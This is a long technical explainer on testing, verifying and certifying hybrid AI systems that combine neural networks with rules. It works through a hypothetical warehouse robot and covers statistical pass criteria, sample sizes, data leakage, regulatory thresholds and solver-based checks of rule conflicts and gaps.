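# Testing and certifying AI systems that combine machine learning and rules

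## Hybrid AI systems and what testing and certification mean

A hybrid AI system is one whose behaviour depends both on components that learned from data and on components that apply explicit rules or reason over stored knowledge. For example, a robot may recognise objects with a neural network and follow written rules about when to brake. Researchers often call such systems neurosymbolic when the learned part is a neural network. Testing a system means measuring its behaviour under stated conditions. Certifying it means that an independent body attests that it meets stated requirements. Hybrid systems are harder to test and certify because rules and neural networks require different methods, and good results for each part separately do not establish how the parts behave together.

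### Learned components, rules and reasoning engines

A learned component is one whose behaviour developers fitted to data. For example, developers can train a neural network to recognise people in pictures without specifying how it should do so. They give it labelled images, and a training procedure adjusts its numerical weights until its outputs match the labels often enough. A rule-based component applies explicit rules, such as "if the temperature exceeds 80 degrees, shut the valve". In *Modular Design Patterns for Hybrid Learning and Reasoning Systems*, van Bekkum, de Boer and colleagues (2021) distinguish the two by the kind of model they use. A statistical model represents dependencies between variables, while a semantic model states concepts, their attributes and their relations. An ontology, a formal catalogue of the kinds of things in a domain, is a semantic model.

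The label "hybrid" has both narrow and broad meanings. In the narrow sense used in acatech's *Hybrid AI*, a briefing from Germany's national academy of science and engineering, it covers systems that combine machine learning with a component that draws its own conclusions. In the broad sense, it covers any mixture of learning and coded knowledge, such as a network trained to respect the laws of physics. Waller, in *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, a presentation for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), even lists large language models as an example. A tester therefore learns little from the label and has to find out which components a system contains and what passes between them.

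Rule-based components come in two forms that need different tests. In hand-coded logic, a programmer writes each condition and each response, and anyone can trace an output to a line of code. A reasoning engine works on a knowledge base, which is a store of facts and rules, and derives conclusions that nobody wrote down. Suppose an airport's knowledge base states that a fuel truck is a vehicle, that a vehicle on a runway closes that runway, and that no aircraft may land on a closed runway. If the engine receives a report of a fuel truck on runway 2, it concludes that no aircraft may land there, although no rule mentions fuel trucks and landings together. Adding one fact to the knowledge base can change conclusions that the person adding it never checked.

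Certification practice already reflects this difference. *End-to-End Trustworthy AI Engineering Lifecycle for Critical Systems*, a white paper from the French aerospace and defence company Thales, notes that existing standards have been enough to certify systems with deterministic logic or simple expert systems, but argues that advanced reasoning engines and many-layered ontologies need a new approach. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an essay on EASA's draft guidance for AI in aviation, reports that the guidance makes a similar distinction between programs in which a person wrote and can trace every rule and engines that draw their own inferences.

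### Four ways of combining them

Van Bekkum and colleagues wanted names for the standard arrangements of a hybrid system, like the names software engineers have for standard program structures. They began with a few elementary steps: training a model, having an expert write one, converting one representation into another, and inferring something from a model. They then combined these steps into larger arrangements, which brought the full set to more than fifteen patterns. *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues, 2026) instead places systems on four scales: reasoning (how explicit its steps are), assurances (what guarantees the system offers), interfacing (how readily people and the system can exchange knowledge) and learning (how far coded knowledge guides it). The assurances scale matters most to a tester. It runs from networks that developers trained without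 any stated requirement, so that all validation has to come from outside, to networks whose architecture prevents them from violating a requirement.

A learned component can turn raw sensor data into symbols that rules can use. Van Bekkum and colleagues describe a robot with a camera that must choose its next action. One neural network detects objects in each image, another tracks them from frame to frame, and an expert has written an ontology of the robot's world. The system uses the tracks and the ontology to derive rules about what will happen next, then applies those rules to the detected objects to select the action. If the detector misses an object, the rules cannot take it into account.

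Knowledge can also shape the learning. Sometimes it prepares the inputs: van Bekkum and colleagues cite a classifier that performed better once an ontology had abstracted the raw data. In other designs it constrains training. Logic Tensor Networks train a neural network to fit its data and, at the same time, to satisfy a set of logical statements. Physics-informed networks do much the same with equations. In simplified form, training minimises

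L = L_data + λ · L_rules

where L_data measures the errors on the training examples, L_rules measures how badly the outputs violate the rules, and λ sets the weight of the rules. The formula also shows why this is weak evidence for a certifier. Training can accept a larger violation in exchange for a better fit, and a small violation on the training data guarantees nothing about new inputs. Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, separate encouraging compliance, which penalties do, from enforcing it, which takes an explicit layer that checks, repairs or rejects outputs.

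A rehabilitation exoskeleton described by acatech moves a stroke patient's paralysed arm. An algorithm learns from brain signals and muscle activity to recognise when the patient intends to move, while rules about gaze direction and arm movement check its predictions and counteract the wrong ones. Researchers call a layer that restricts a learning agent's actions in this way a shield. *GURU* (2026), a design for automating engineering and operations, uses a constraint solver for its checks, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once.

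In AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's system for proving theorems, a learned neural network suggests how a proof might continue, including intermediate lemmas, and the symbolic proof checker Lean accepts the result only if every step follows. A bad suggestion only wastes computing time. AlphaProof cannot explain why it proposed a particular lemma, as Chiatti and colleagues point out, but the correctness of the proof does not depend on an explanation.

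Not every hybrid can offer the same guarantee. Everything Lean has to check is in the formal text of the proof. The camera robot's rules depend on a network's description of the world, and they can't check whether that description is accurate.

### A warehouse robot

A hypothetical warehouse robot carries goods at 1.5 metres per second. A neural network detects people in the camera image and estimates their distance. A hand-coded rule stops the robot when the estimate falls below 1.6 metres. The robot's operating domain is the set of stated conditions that its makers designed it for and in which its test results apply. These conditions might include the lighting, floor surface and staff clothing.

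Robustness is the ability to keep performance within stated limits when inputs or conditions vary. If low sun through a loading door washes out the image and pushes the distance error past its limit, that is a robustness failure, even if nobody is near the robot. Safety is freedom from unacceptable risk of harm to people, property or the environment. The robot can be unsafe even when the network estimates the distance correctly and the rule triggers as specified, for example if it brakes so sharply that its load slides onto a worker's foot. Security is resistance to deliberate attack or manipulation. An intruder who edits a settings file to change the threshold to 0.6 metres causes a security failure, which testing in bad light would not reveal.

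According to the Thales white paper, AI blurs the line between safety and security because a wrong output can result from malice or from unexpected natural conditions. For example, someone whose patterned jacket hides them from the network may have chosen it for that purpose or simply because they liked it. The cause still matters for testing because attackers search for the network's weakest point. Trials under ordinary conditions, where weather and clothing vary by chance, therefore give little evidence about attacks.

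### Testing, formal verification, conformity assessment and certification

Testing means running a system, or part of it, on chosen cases and comparing the results with a pass criterion, which is a measurable threshold with a confidence level. For example, engineers might drive a robot towards a dummy several hundred times and count how often it stops. They learn how the robot behaved in those runs and can use statistics to estimate how it would behave in similar conditions.

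Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a stated property holds for every input in a stated set. For the stopping rule, it is almost trivial to prove that the controller issues a stop command for every distance estimate below 1.6 metres. Proving properties of the neural network is much harder. Engineers can sometimes prove that small changes to the pixels shift the distance estimate by no more than a given amount, though Chiatti and colleagues warn that guarantees for neural networks often rest on simplified assumptions or heavy computation. The warehouse needs the network to find every person, but that property is hard even to state mathematically, because nobody has a complete mathematical definition of which images show a person.

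Conformity assessment means showing that specified requirements are met, whether they come from a law, a standard or a contract. The evidence can include test reports, proofs, design documents and inspections. Either the robot's manufacturer or an outside body may carry out the assessment. Certification requires a third party to formally attest that a product, process or management system meets stated requirements. A manufacturer that assesses its own robot and declares that it conforms has completed a conformity assessment but has not had the robot certified. A company may also hold a certificate for its quality management, but this is weak evidence that a particular robot stops in time.

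Computer scientists often use "certification" in another sense. Marra and colleagues, for example, mainly mean using a symbolic layer to check or enforce a formal specification on a model's outputs. This is close to formal verification and doesn't require a third party. When a writer claims that hybrids are easier to certify, it helps to check which sense they intend.

### Why two sound components can fail together

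Suppose both parts of the robot have passed their own tests. The network found the people in thousands of images, and its distance estimates stayed within an agreed error. The rule produced a stop for every number below 1.6 that engineers entered. Now a person stands slightly closer than 1.6 metres, and the network, still within its permitted error, estimates the distance as slightly more than 1.6. The rule correctly issues no stop, so the robot drives on even though both components have met their specifications.

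Each test relied on an assumption about the other component. Whoever set the permitted error did not have to check how much error the stopping rule could tolerate, and whoever tested the rule assumed that its input was the true distance. "Distance" may also mean different things in the two components. The network might measure from the camera to the middle of the person's body, while the rule's author meant the gap between the bumper and the person's foot. Engineers make such assumptions explicit by writing an interface contract, which states what a component assumes about its inputs and guarantees about its outputs.

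Learned symbols can also acquire meanings that nobody intended. Marra and colleagues describe a driving system that must stop at red lights and for pedestrians. Since both call for the same action, the network may learn to represent pedestrians as red lights and still pass every test of stopping. Researchers call this a reasoning shortcut. The fault appears when engineers reuse the learned concepts in an emergency vehicle, which may cross a red light but must still stop for pedestrians. A simpler shortcut can arise when a network sees three images of handwritten digits and the only training requirement is that the first two digits add up to the third. A network that labels every image 0 satisfies this rule, because 0 + 0 = 0.

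Researchers disagree about how far better engineering can close the gap. Van Bekkum and colleagues were fairly hopeful in 2021 that specifying and verifying each component and the interactions between them would allow validation of the whole. Chiatti and colleagues looked at industrial systems whose developers design and optimise each module independently. They found that these systems lack formal guarantees on overall behaviour and that errors spread through them. The Thales white paper adds interface tests, simulated scenarios and stress tests to the separate checks on each part. These tests can find failures in how the parts work together, but they cover only chosen cases. Marra and colleagues say that establishing when guarantees on components carry over to the complete system is an open research problem.

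### The claim that hybrid designs are easier to certify

Many people who build or fund hybrid systems nevertheless expect them to be easier to certify than purely learned ones. DARPA (2022), the research agency of the US Department of Defense, explained why when it announced its Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning programme. It argued that engineers can give assurances for symbolic systems, but that those systems cope badly with real-world uncertainty, while learned systems lack transparency and robustness. Deeply integrating the two should therefore produce systems that are both robust and assured. In DARPA's *ANSRs to Hard AI Questions* (2023), the programme's manager, Alvaro Velasquez, called this integration the key to trust in autonomous systems. CERTAIN's *Method*, from a European centre for trustworthy AI, likewise attributes some of the distrust of AI to black-box methods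 and presents hybrids as the remedy.

There are several reasons to hope that combining rules with machine learning will make systems easier to certify. People can read rules and prove things about them. A rule layer can keep a system within limits whatever the network outputs, which might let an assessor concentrate on a small layer instead of a very large network. Marra and colleagues hypothesise that coded knowledge reduces what the network has to learn, so a smaller model and less data may suffice. When something goes wrong, investigators can follow the explicit steps from recognised symbols to decision. Assessors also have long experience with simple rule systems. Marra and colleagues conclude that symbolic structure "can sometimes make certification tractable".

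Most of these reasons are weaker when the rules depend on perception. A shield's guarantees hold only under assumptions about perception and the environment, and the network that the shield is meant to constrain also supplies the information the shield relies on. The explicit steps show how symbols led to a decision, but not how the network produced the symbols. *World2Rules* (Wang, Patrikar and Scherer, 2026) also describes the manual specification of safety rules as "incomplete and error-prone", and presents a program that learns rules from aviation data instead. The program's F1 score, which combines the share of true cases found with the share of detections that were correct, was 23.6% higher than that of a purely neural method. An assessor can read the learned rules but also has to examine the data they were learned from.

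The institutions do not yet have a finished procedure for testing and certifying hybrid AI. acatech lists missing guidelines and benchmarks among the field's open problems, and EASA (2026) was taking comments until 12 August on draft guidance that extends its framework to symbolic AI. According to DARPA's *ANSR* programme description, a trustworthy system needs more than a readable set of rules. It must also withstand adversarial disturbances and those typical of its domain, and it needs an assurance framework that combines varied evidence on safety and risk.

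DARPA's announcements state what a research programme hoped to achieve, and CERTAIN describes its own approach, but neither reports that a hybrid passed certification with less effort. A fair comparison would build the same function once as a purely learned system and once as a hybrid, then assess both against the same requirements. It would have to establish whether the rules make it possible to prove a safety property of the whole system, including perception, and whether such a proof reduces the evidence that an independent body requires before it issues a certificate.

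## Setting test conditions, pass criteria and sample sizes

Before engineers can test a hybrid system, they have to define its intended use and operating domain, identify the hazards and decide how often the system may fail. They then set a requirement for the whole system, requirements for each component and finally pass criteria. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes a similar sequence as standard practice in safety engineering. Learned components complicate it because they have no written description of their function to test against.

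### From intended use to component requirements

Suppose the maker intends the warehouse robot to carry goods between shelves and packing tables in buildings where trained staff use the same aisles. The operating domain specifies this use as conditions that someone can check: light between 100 and 1,000 lux, a dry concrete floor, loads of up to 50 kilograms, and adults in work clothes or high-visibility vests. A wet floor or a visiting child is outside this domain, so no test result covers either. The National Academies recommend dividing the domain into a catalogue of scenarios, such as a person half hidden by a pallet, and including any attacks that the system must withstand. Such a catalogue is easier to write for a warehouse than for a public road, where far more can happen.

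The main hazard is that the robot drives into someone. Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms (2023), in *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing*, argue that the risk analysis has to determine how often this is allowed to happen. They write that engineers take the likelihood of a failure as given in conventional risk management, but for a learned component they have to set a target likelihood, which becomes the minimum performance requirement.

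For example, the robot's maker might propose a limit of 1 missed stop in 10,000 encounters. A robot that meets 20 people a day on 250 working days a year has 5,000 encounters a year, so the limit allows it one missed stop every two years. If 1 missed stop in 100 causes a serious injury, a fleet of 50 robots would seriously injure someone about every four years. The maker may decide that this is too often and tighten the limit or slow the robot down. The example keeps the limit at 1 in 10,000 because that is already demanding to test.

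The engineers then divide the requirement among the components, starting with distance. At 1.5 metres per second, the robot travels 0.45 metres during the 0.3-second delay between image and brake, and another 0.75 metres while it brakes at 1.5 metres per second squared, so it needs 1.2 metres to stop. The rule triggers at 1.6 metres, which leaves a margin of 0.4 metres. If the engineers reserve 0.1 metres as clearance, the network may overestimate the distance by at most 0.3 metres. These figures assume that the person stands still. Someone walking towards the robot would use up the margin, so the engineers define an encounter as an approach to a person standing in the robot's path. They need a separate criterion for people who walk.

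They also divide up the permitted failures. In 100,000 encounters, they might allow the network 8 failures, the brakes 1 and the controller that runs the rule 1, for a total of 10. This sum is a safe upper limit even if failures tend to coincide. Designers of backup systems multiply failure rates instead, which requires the failures to be independent. The network's failures are counted per encounter rather than per image. An error rate per image does not directly give the rate of missed stops, because a network that misses a person in one image may find the same person a tenth of a second later.

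Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, consider it relatively straightforward to set an error-rate requirement for object detection. Setting one is harder for a learned controller, whose developers must translate safety into the reward signals that guide its training. The target is also partly an economic choice. According to the National Academies, it depends on the cost of collecting data, the error rate that results and the cost of handling the remaining errors elsewhere in the design. The Academies also want a separate team to write the requirements for test data, and suggest having several teams draft them independently, since agreement between the drafts is a sign that the requirements are valid.

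### What makes a criterion testable

A testable pass criterion specifies a quantity, a population of cases, a threshold and a confidence level. With a vague criterion such as "the robot reliably detects people", two testers could watch the same trial and disagree about the result. For the robot, the quantity is the share of encounters in which it fails to stop before contact. The population is all encounters in the operating domain, in the proportions in which they occur at work. The threshold is 1 in 10,000 and the confidence level is 95%.

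A poorly chosen measure can make a useless system look excellent. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) discusses a skin cancer detection app advertised as 99.8% accurate. Melanoma is so rare in the general population that a program which always answered "no melanoma" could score about as well. Its recall, the share of actual cases it finds, would be zero. The robot's network needs a measure similar to recall, since most of its images show an empty aisle.

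The population matters just as much. Bensalem and colleagues write the failure rate as a sum over all possible inputs x:

failure rate = Σ O(x) · [1 if the system is wrong on x, otherwise 0]

O(x), the operational profile, is the probability that input x occurs in use. The same network therefore has different failure rates in two warehouses if one has more dark corners. IEC 61508, a general functional safety standard, calls this failure rate the probability of failure on demand.

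In a test at 95% confidence, a robot whose true failure rate is above the threshold has at most a 5% chance of passing. This does not mean that a robot that passed has a 95% probability of being safe enough, because that probability also depends on how reliable such robots usually are.

### The functional-trustworthiness method

*Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune et al., 2025) turns these ideas into an audit method for TÜV Austria, a testing company that offers certificates based on the method. The paper calls a learned model functionally trustworthy if the model meets risk-based minimum requirements in a statistical test on independent samples from a defined application domain.

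Schweighofer and colleagues define the domain in three parts: the intended use and operating conditions, the technical requirements for the inputs, and the procedure for drawing test samples. The sampling procedure determines what a score means. They give the example of a system that looks for scratches on painted metal parts, of which 80% are blue and 20% red. In a simple random sample, the system can reach 80% accuracy by judging every blue part correctly and every red part wrongly. If the testers draw equal numbers of each colour, 80% accuracy implies at least 60% on the red parts. A buyer who mostly paints parts red therefore cannot interpret the score without knowing how the testers drew the sample.

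The minimum requirements come from the business purpose, legal duties and the risk analysis. Some desired properties, such as whether a user can intervene in time, cannot be expressed as a number and need a qualitative assessment. For the others, the auditors start from the hypothesis that the system does not meet the requirement, and reject it only if the test results would be sufficiently unlikely if it were true. Suppose the requirement is an accuracy above 90% and the system answers 94% of the test cases correctly. With 100 cases, a system with a true accuracy of only 90% would do at least this well with a probability of 11.7%, so the result is not enough for a pass at the usual 5% significance level. With 200 cases and the same score, the probability falls to 3.2% and the system passes.

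An audit usually tests several requirements, and each test adds another chance of error. With ten independent tests at the 5% level, the probability of at least one false pass can reach 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Schweighofer and colleagues therefore control the error rate for the whole family of tests. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error by the number of tests. If the robot's maker wants to claim at most 1 missed stop in 10,000 for each of five lighting conditions, each claim must be tested at the 1% level, which raises the required number of encounters without a failure from 29,956 to 46,050 per condition.

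The correction isn't needed for the approval decision if the robot must pass all five tests to go on sale. A robot that violates one requirement then has at most a 5% chance of approval, because it has to pass the test it should fail. The correction does matter when the certificate makes separate claims, because it reduces the chance that any of them is false. It also matters when developers test ten versions of a network and submit whichever one passes.

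### Badly defined domains and data leakage

The white paper lists mistakes from TÜV Austria's audits that can leave a correct calculation resting on the wrong data. Some developers trained and tested a system only on data from Germany, Austria and Switzerland but planned to sell it across Europe. Others left the recording equipment out of the domain definition, or applied image filters to simulate operating conditions they had never recorded. Darkening daytime images for the robot would be a similar shortcut, because it would not reproduce the glare of a forklift's headlamps in a dark aisle.

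People have to interpret even a careful definition. Schweighofer and colleagues adopt the approach of product liability law and rely on how an average informed user would understand it. This is sensible, but two laboratories could still read "ordinary work clothes" differently, draw different samples and reach different verdicts on the same robot. The statistical confidence level does not account for that source of error.

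Data leakage occurs when information that should be unavailable to the model helps it during training or testing. The score then overstates how well the model will perform on new cases. Researchers training a network to detect pneumonia randomly split 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients into 80% for training and 20% for validation. Images of the same patient ended up in both sets, so the network could recognise patients instead of the disease. When the researchers later split the data by patient, performance fell.

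Leakage can also occur when data are recorded or prepared. Schweighofer and colleagues describe a hypothetical classifier of bird calls that learns to distinguish audio file formats because the recordings of each species came from a different source. In their audits, they found images from one video sequence in both the training and the test data. They also found that developers had normalised a whole dataset before splitting it, so the test cases influenced the training inputs. The robot's developers could easily split a video sequence in the same way, since neighbouring frames show the same person in the same pose. They should put each recording session entirely in either the training or the test data, and preferably do the same with each warehouse and group of staff.

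Nessler and colleagues go further and reject fixed test sets for certification. Once developers know that a certificate depends on a particular dataset, they argue, nobody can rule out that information about it will reach the training process. They want testers to draw fresh random samples after training ends. This is expensive, and a fixed set has the advantage of giving every product the same test. Nessler and colleagues accept fixed sets for comparing research methods, where the aim is to learn which method works better, not whether a product is fit for use.

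### How many encounters the robot needs

If the robot misses a stop with probability p, and encounters are independent, the probability that it stops correctly n times in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The testers want this to be at most 5% for a robot at the limit, which gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For p = 1 in 10,000, the result rounds up to 29,956 encounters without a missed stop, and for p = 1 in 1,000, it rounds up to 2,995. Dividing 3 by p gives a useful approximation.

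If the plan allows some failures, the testers need the smallest n for which a robot at the limit would have that many failures or fewer at most 5% of the time. The binomial distribution gives these numbers of encounters at 95% confidence:

| Missed stops allowed | To show at most 1 in 1,000 | To show at most 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
| 1 | 4,742 | 47,437 |
| 2 | 6,294 | 62,956 |

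If the testers planned for no failures and the robot misses one stop in its 29,956 encounters, the data support a rate of at most 1 in 10,000 with only 80% confidence. At 95% confidence, they support a rate of at most about 1 in 6,300. If the testers then extend the test to 47,437 encounters and accept the single failure, the robot gets two chances to pass. A robot exactly at the limit would pass this two-stage procedure about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. The testers therefore have to choose the number of permitted failures, or a proper two-stage plan, before they begin. If the developers repair the network after the failure, the repaired network is a different one and needs a new test on new cases.

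A strict test also rejects good robots. A robot that misses 1 stop in 20,000 is twice as good as required, but it would complete 29,956 encounters without a failure only 22% of the time. Even a robot that misses 1 in 100,000 would fail about a quarter of the tests. Schweighofer and colleagues point out that, with a given sample, testers cannot reduce both the chance of passing a bad robot and the chance of failing a good one. A maker that wants a good chance of passing needs either a much better robot or a larger test that permits a few failures.

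This sample size assumes that the runs are independent. If the testers drive the robot past the same dummy in the same aisle 30 times, they learn much less than from 30 different situations. Survey statisticians roughly correct for this by multiplying the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs in each situation and ρ is the correlation between them. With 30 runs per situation and a correlation of 0.1, the robot would need almost four times as many runs, or about 117,000.

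### Evidence about rarer failures

The same calculation shows why random testing cannot establish very low failure rates. A test with a dummy every two minutes would take about 1,000 hours to reach 29,956 encounters. Showing at most 1 missed stop in a million would take about 100,000 hours, or more than 11 years of nonstop testing, and the developers would have changed the software long before the end. The National Academies add that learning methods tend to give up accuracy on rare cases to gain it on common ones. The network is therefore probably weakest on rare cases, and a random sample contains few of them.

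Stratified sampling addresses this by dividing the population into groups and sampling each one separately. Suppose low sun through the loading door affects 2% of the robot's encounters. A random sample of 29,956 would include about 600 of them, and if the robot missed none, the testers could conclude only that it misses at most about 1 in 200 in low sun. The testers can instead stage 2,995 low-sun encounters and, if the robot misses none, support a limit of 1 in 1,000. At that limit, low sun would contribute 0.02 × 0.001, or 2 missed stops in 100,000, to the overall rate. That leaves 8 in 100,000 for the other encounters, and the testers would need about 36,700 of those without a failure to support that limit, before any correction for making two claims.

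The total number of tests has gone up, but the testers have learned much more about a dangerous condition. Stratification reduces the number of tests only if they have other reasons to believe that most encounters are easy. They also need to know how common each group is. In a west-facing warehouse where low sun affects 10% of encounters, its contribution rises fivefold. Nessler and colleagues allow testers to sample critical regions more heavily if they adjust the performance measure to match, but require a precise mathematical justification for each application.

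Simulation lets testers create dangerous or rare situations without endangering anyone. In rare-event simulation, they make failures more common than in reality and correct for this afterwards. Importance sampling draws difficult cases more often and gives each a smaller weight. Multilevel splitting breaks a rare event into steps. If a missed stop requires four successive steps, each with a probability of 1 in 10 once the previous one has occurred, testers can estimate each probability from a modest sample and multiply the four to get 1 in 10,000. Bensalem and colleagues mention that splitting has been used to estimate how often small changes to an input mislead a neural network.

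These methods reduce the random error in the simulated failure rate, but they do not make the simulator realistic. Bensalem and colleagues note that a photo-realistic image may still differ from a real one, so engineers need a rigorous argument that the difference doesn't affect the result. If the reflection from a sheet of plastic wrap confuses the network but the simulator never produces that reflection, a billion simulated encounters will not reveal the failure. Testers can compare simulated and real results for common situations, but they then have to assume that the agreement extends to rare ones.

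Prior evidence can also reduce the number of tests. Bayesian statistics combines this evidence with new results by giving the failure rate a probability distribution before the test. An assessor can rarely justify a complete distribution but may be able to defend a single statement about it. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), a study of autonomous vehicles, gives the example of being 80% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. Conservative Bayesian inference considers every distribution that fits the statement and uses the one that leads to the least favourable conclusion. According to *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025), this worst-case distribution is a cautious reading of limited evidence, not a description of what the assessor believes.

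For the robot, suppose earlier evidence justifies a confidence θ that the miss rate is at most ε, and the requirement is a higher rate b. In the worst case, the rate is exactly ε with probability θ and otherwise only just above b. After n encounters without a failure, the odds that the robot meets the requirement are

θ / (1 − θ) · ((1 − ε) / (1 − b))ⁿ

With 80% prior confidence that the failure rate is at most 1 in 100,000, about 17,300 failure-free encounters are enough for 95% confidence that it is at most 1 in 10,000. This reduction in testing depends entirely on the prior evidence. If the evidence supports 80% confidence only in the required rate itself, then ε equals b, the second factor is 1, and no number of failure-free tests raises the worst-case confidence above 80%.

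*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that when tests may be dependent and prior evidence is weak, a long run of successes can eventually lower an assessor's conservative confidence. A system that falls slightly short of the requirement may also produce such a run if each test resembles the previous one. The study therefore advises assessors to gather enough other evidence before starting operational testing.

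Incomplete records require similar caution. Suppose a log shows two failures but not which of two failure modes caused each. Under the approach in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026), an assessor would calculate the confidence for every possible split of the failures between the two modes (none and two, one each, two and none) and use the lowest.

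### Can a number express "appropriate" accuracy?

The EU's 2024 AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity", but gives no threshold for any of them. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) explains that the appropriate level of accuracy depends on a system's intended purpose and on the generally acknowledged state of the art. Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing High-Risk Systems*, likewise conclude that assessors have to interpret such terms for each use and its risks.

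Nessler and colleagues considered the 2023 draft's lack of testable quality requirements a basic failure. They warned that assessment without statistical tests could create false trust in poorly tested systems. TÜV AUSTRIA's *Requirements and Proposed Solutions for the Assessment of AI Systems*, a position paper from the same year, called for statistical evaluation to be the binding core of conformity assessment and rejected reviewing risky applications through documents alone. TÜV AUSTRIA sells such evaluations and so has a commercial interest in requiring them, but the argument does not depend on this, because a robot can miss 1 in 500 required stops even if its documents describe a careful development process.

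Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues argue that uniform thresholds cannot work. Developers have to choose the measures, how to weigh them, the test data and the acceptable level of performance, and each choice involves a judgement about which harms are tolerable. They suggest that a program that replaces dermatologists' check-ups should outperform dermatologists, while one that only supplements visits to a general practitioner might be useful at a lower level of performance. If the threshold is based on human performance, someone still has to choose between the average doctor and the best one.

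Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) add in *Lost in Vagueness* that a robustness threshold is meaningless unless it is clear which aspect of performance must remain stable and against which changes. They compare two networks that diagnose disease from medical images. Researchers tested the kidney cancer network by deliberately manipulating the images, and the tuberculosis network by switching from Chinese to American patients. Both studies used the same measure of performance, but a five-point drop would mean something different in each. Tamponi and colleagues therefore propose general standards for principles and terms, and domain-specific standards to guide the choice of tests, measures and thresholds.

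The two sides are closer than they first appear. Nessler and colleagues derive the minimum values from the risks of each application rather than wanting one number for every product. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues want developers to document and justify their thresholds, and do not oppose measurement. The two sides still disagree about whether the law should require a statistical test and who decides that the chosen number is strict enough.

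*Governance-as-Code* (2026) proposes a compromise in which the provider declares a threshold and an automated check compares it with a minimum for the domain:

threshold = max(floor, baseline − δ)

The baseline is the robustness that the provider claims in its technical documentation, and δ is the largest loss that the provider declares tolerable. If the provider claims 97% and tolerates a loss of 3 points, and the floor is 90%, the system has to reach 94%. The formula makes the judgement visible, so it can be audited. But with the same tolerated loss and floor, a provider that claims 92% would only have to reach 90%, so the protection comes mainly from the floor. *Governance-as-Code* would take the floor from a published benchmark or, once available, a harmonised standard (a European standard that can give a presumption of conformity with the law).

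The planned European standards may not supply such floors. The standards bodies have reorganised the series, whose second part was to cover accuracy and robustness together. Each now has its own part, and Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, lists the second part under transparency in July. DIN, the German standards institute, began its project for the accuracy part on 4 August 2026, according to its *AI trustworthiness framework* page, and gives the same date for robustness. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* entry describes the accuracy draft as not specific to any sector, so it is unlikely to set a missed-stop rate for warehouse robots. The duties for high-risk systems apply from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system, according to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank. Unless a more specific standard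 appears by then, the robot's maker will have to justify 1 in 10,000 from its own risk analysis.

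## Testing the rules and the knowledge base

Before the robot moves, engineers can use a program to search its rules for conflicts, gaps, redundancy, circular reasoning and rules that can never apply. They then decide which rules take priority and ask experts whether the rules express what the experts meant. Preece and Shinghal point out in *Foundation and Application of Knowledge Base Verification* that such a search finds anomalies, which are symptoms of probable errors. Someone still has to decide whether each anomaly is a mistake.

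Suppose the warehouse robot's network returns the distance d to the nearest person in metres, or 20 if it sees nobody. The controller then sets the speed v, in metres per second, by three rules:

- Stopping rule: if d < 1.6, then v = 0.
- Driving rule: if d ≥ 1.6, then v is at most 1.5.
- Exit rule: if the robot is blocking an emergency exit, it keeps moving slowly, with v between 0.1 and 0.3.

### Conflicts and gaps

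Two rules conflict if the same situation triggers both and no action satisfies both. Engineers can look for conflicts with an SMT solver, a constraint solver that also handles formulas about numbers. The solver returns an example if all the formulas can be true at once, and "unsatisfiable" if they can't.

The engineers have to check situations that trigger two rules together. Checking only whether all three rules can be true isn't enough, because the solver would return "satisfiable" with the example of a robot driving along an empty aisle. The engineers first check whether a person can be nearer than 1.6 metres while the robot is blocking an exit, and the solver returns an example with d = 1.2. They then fix these inputs and check whether any speed satisfies all the rules. The solver returns "unsatisfiable", because v would have to be both 0 and at least 0.1. Many solvers can also list the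 formulas that contradict each other, in this case the stopping rule and the exit rule.

*LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025), which describes a tool for checking such rules, calls this a situational conflict because the rules clash only in some situations. In a vacuous conflict, triggering a rule always leads to a violation. *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (Feng, Townsend and colleagues, 2024) reports nine case studies in which lawyers, ethicists, engineers and others used the tool on 233 rules for systems such as care robots and drones. The rules contained 62 issues. The tool also diagnoses the issues it finds. In an example from *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026), one rule required a system to track a patient's vital signs outdoors and another forbade this after the patient's consent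 changed. The diagnosis listed both rules and the situation in which they clashed.

The robot's rules also have a gap. If the camera drops a frame, the network returns no distance, so neither the stopping rule nor the driving rule fires. The controller's code then determines what the robot does. If the controller keeps its last command, the robot may keep driving at 1.5 metres per second with no information about who is ahead.

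To find gaps, engineers use the solver to search for an input that triggers no rule. If they declare d as an ordinary number, the solver finds none, because every number is either below 1.6 or at least 1.6, and the rules appear complete. The solver can find the gap, which is the case where no distance exists, only if the engineers add a variable for whether there is a distance, because a proof of completeness covers only the inputs that the model includes.

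The obvious repair, stopping the robot when there is no distance, creates a new conflict with the exit rule, so the engineers have to repeat the conflict check after every repair. *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* (2024) advises resolving conflicts before checking whether a rule set is insufficient. A rule set is insufficient if a system could obey every rule and still do something undesirable. The robot's rules are insufficient if, for example, they allow it to reverse into someone its forward-facing camera can't see.

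### Redundant, circular and unreachable rules

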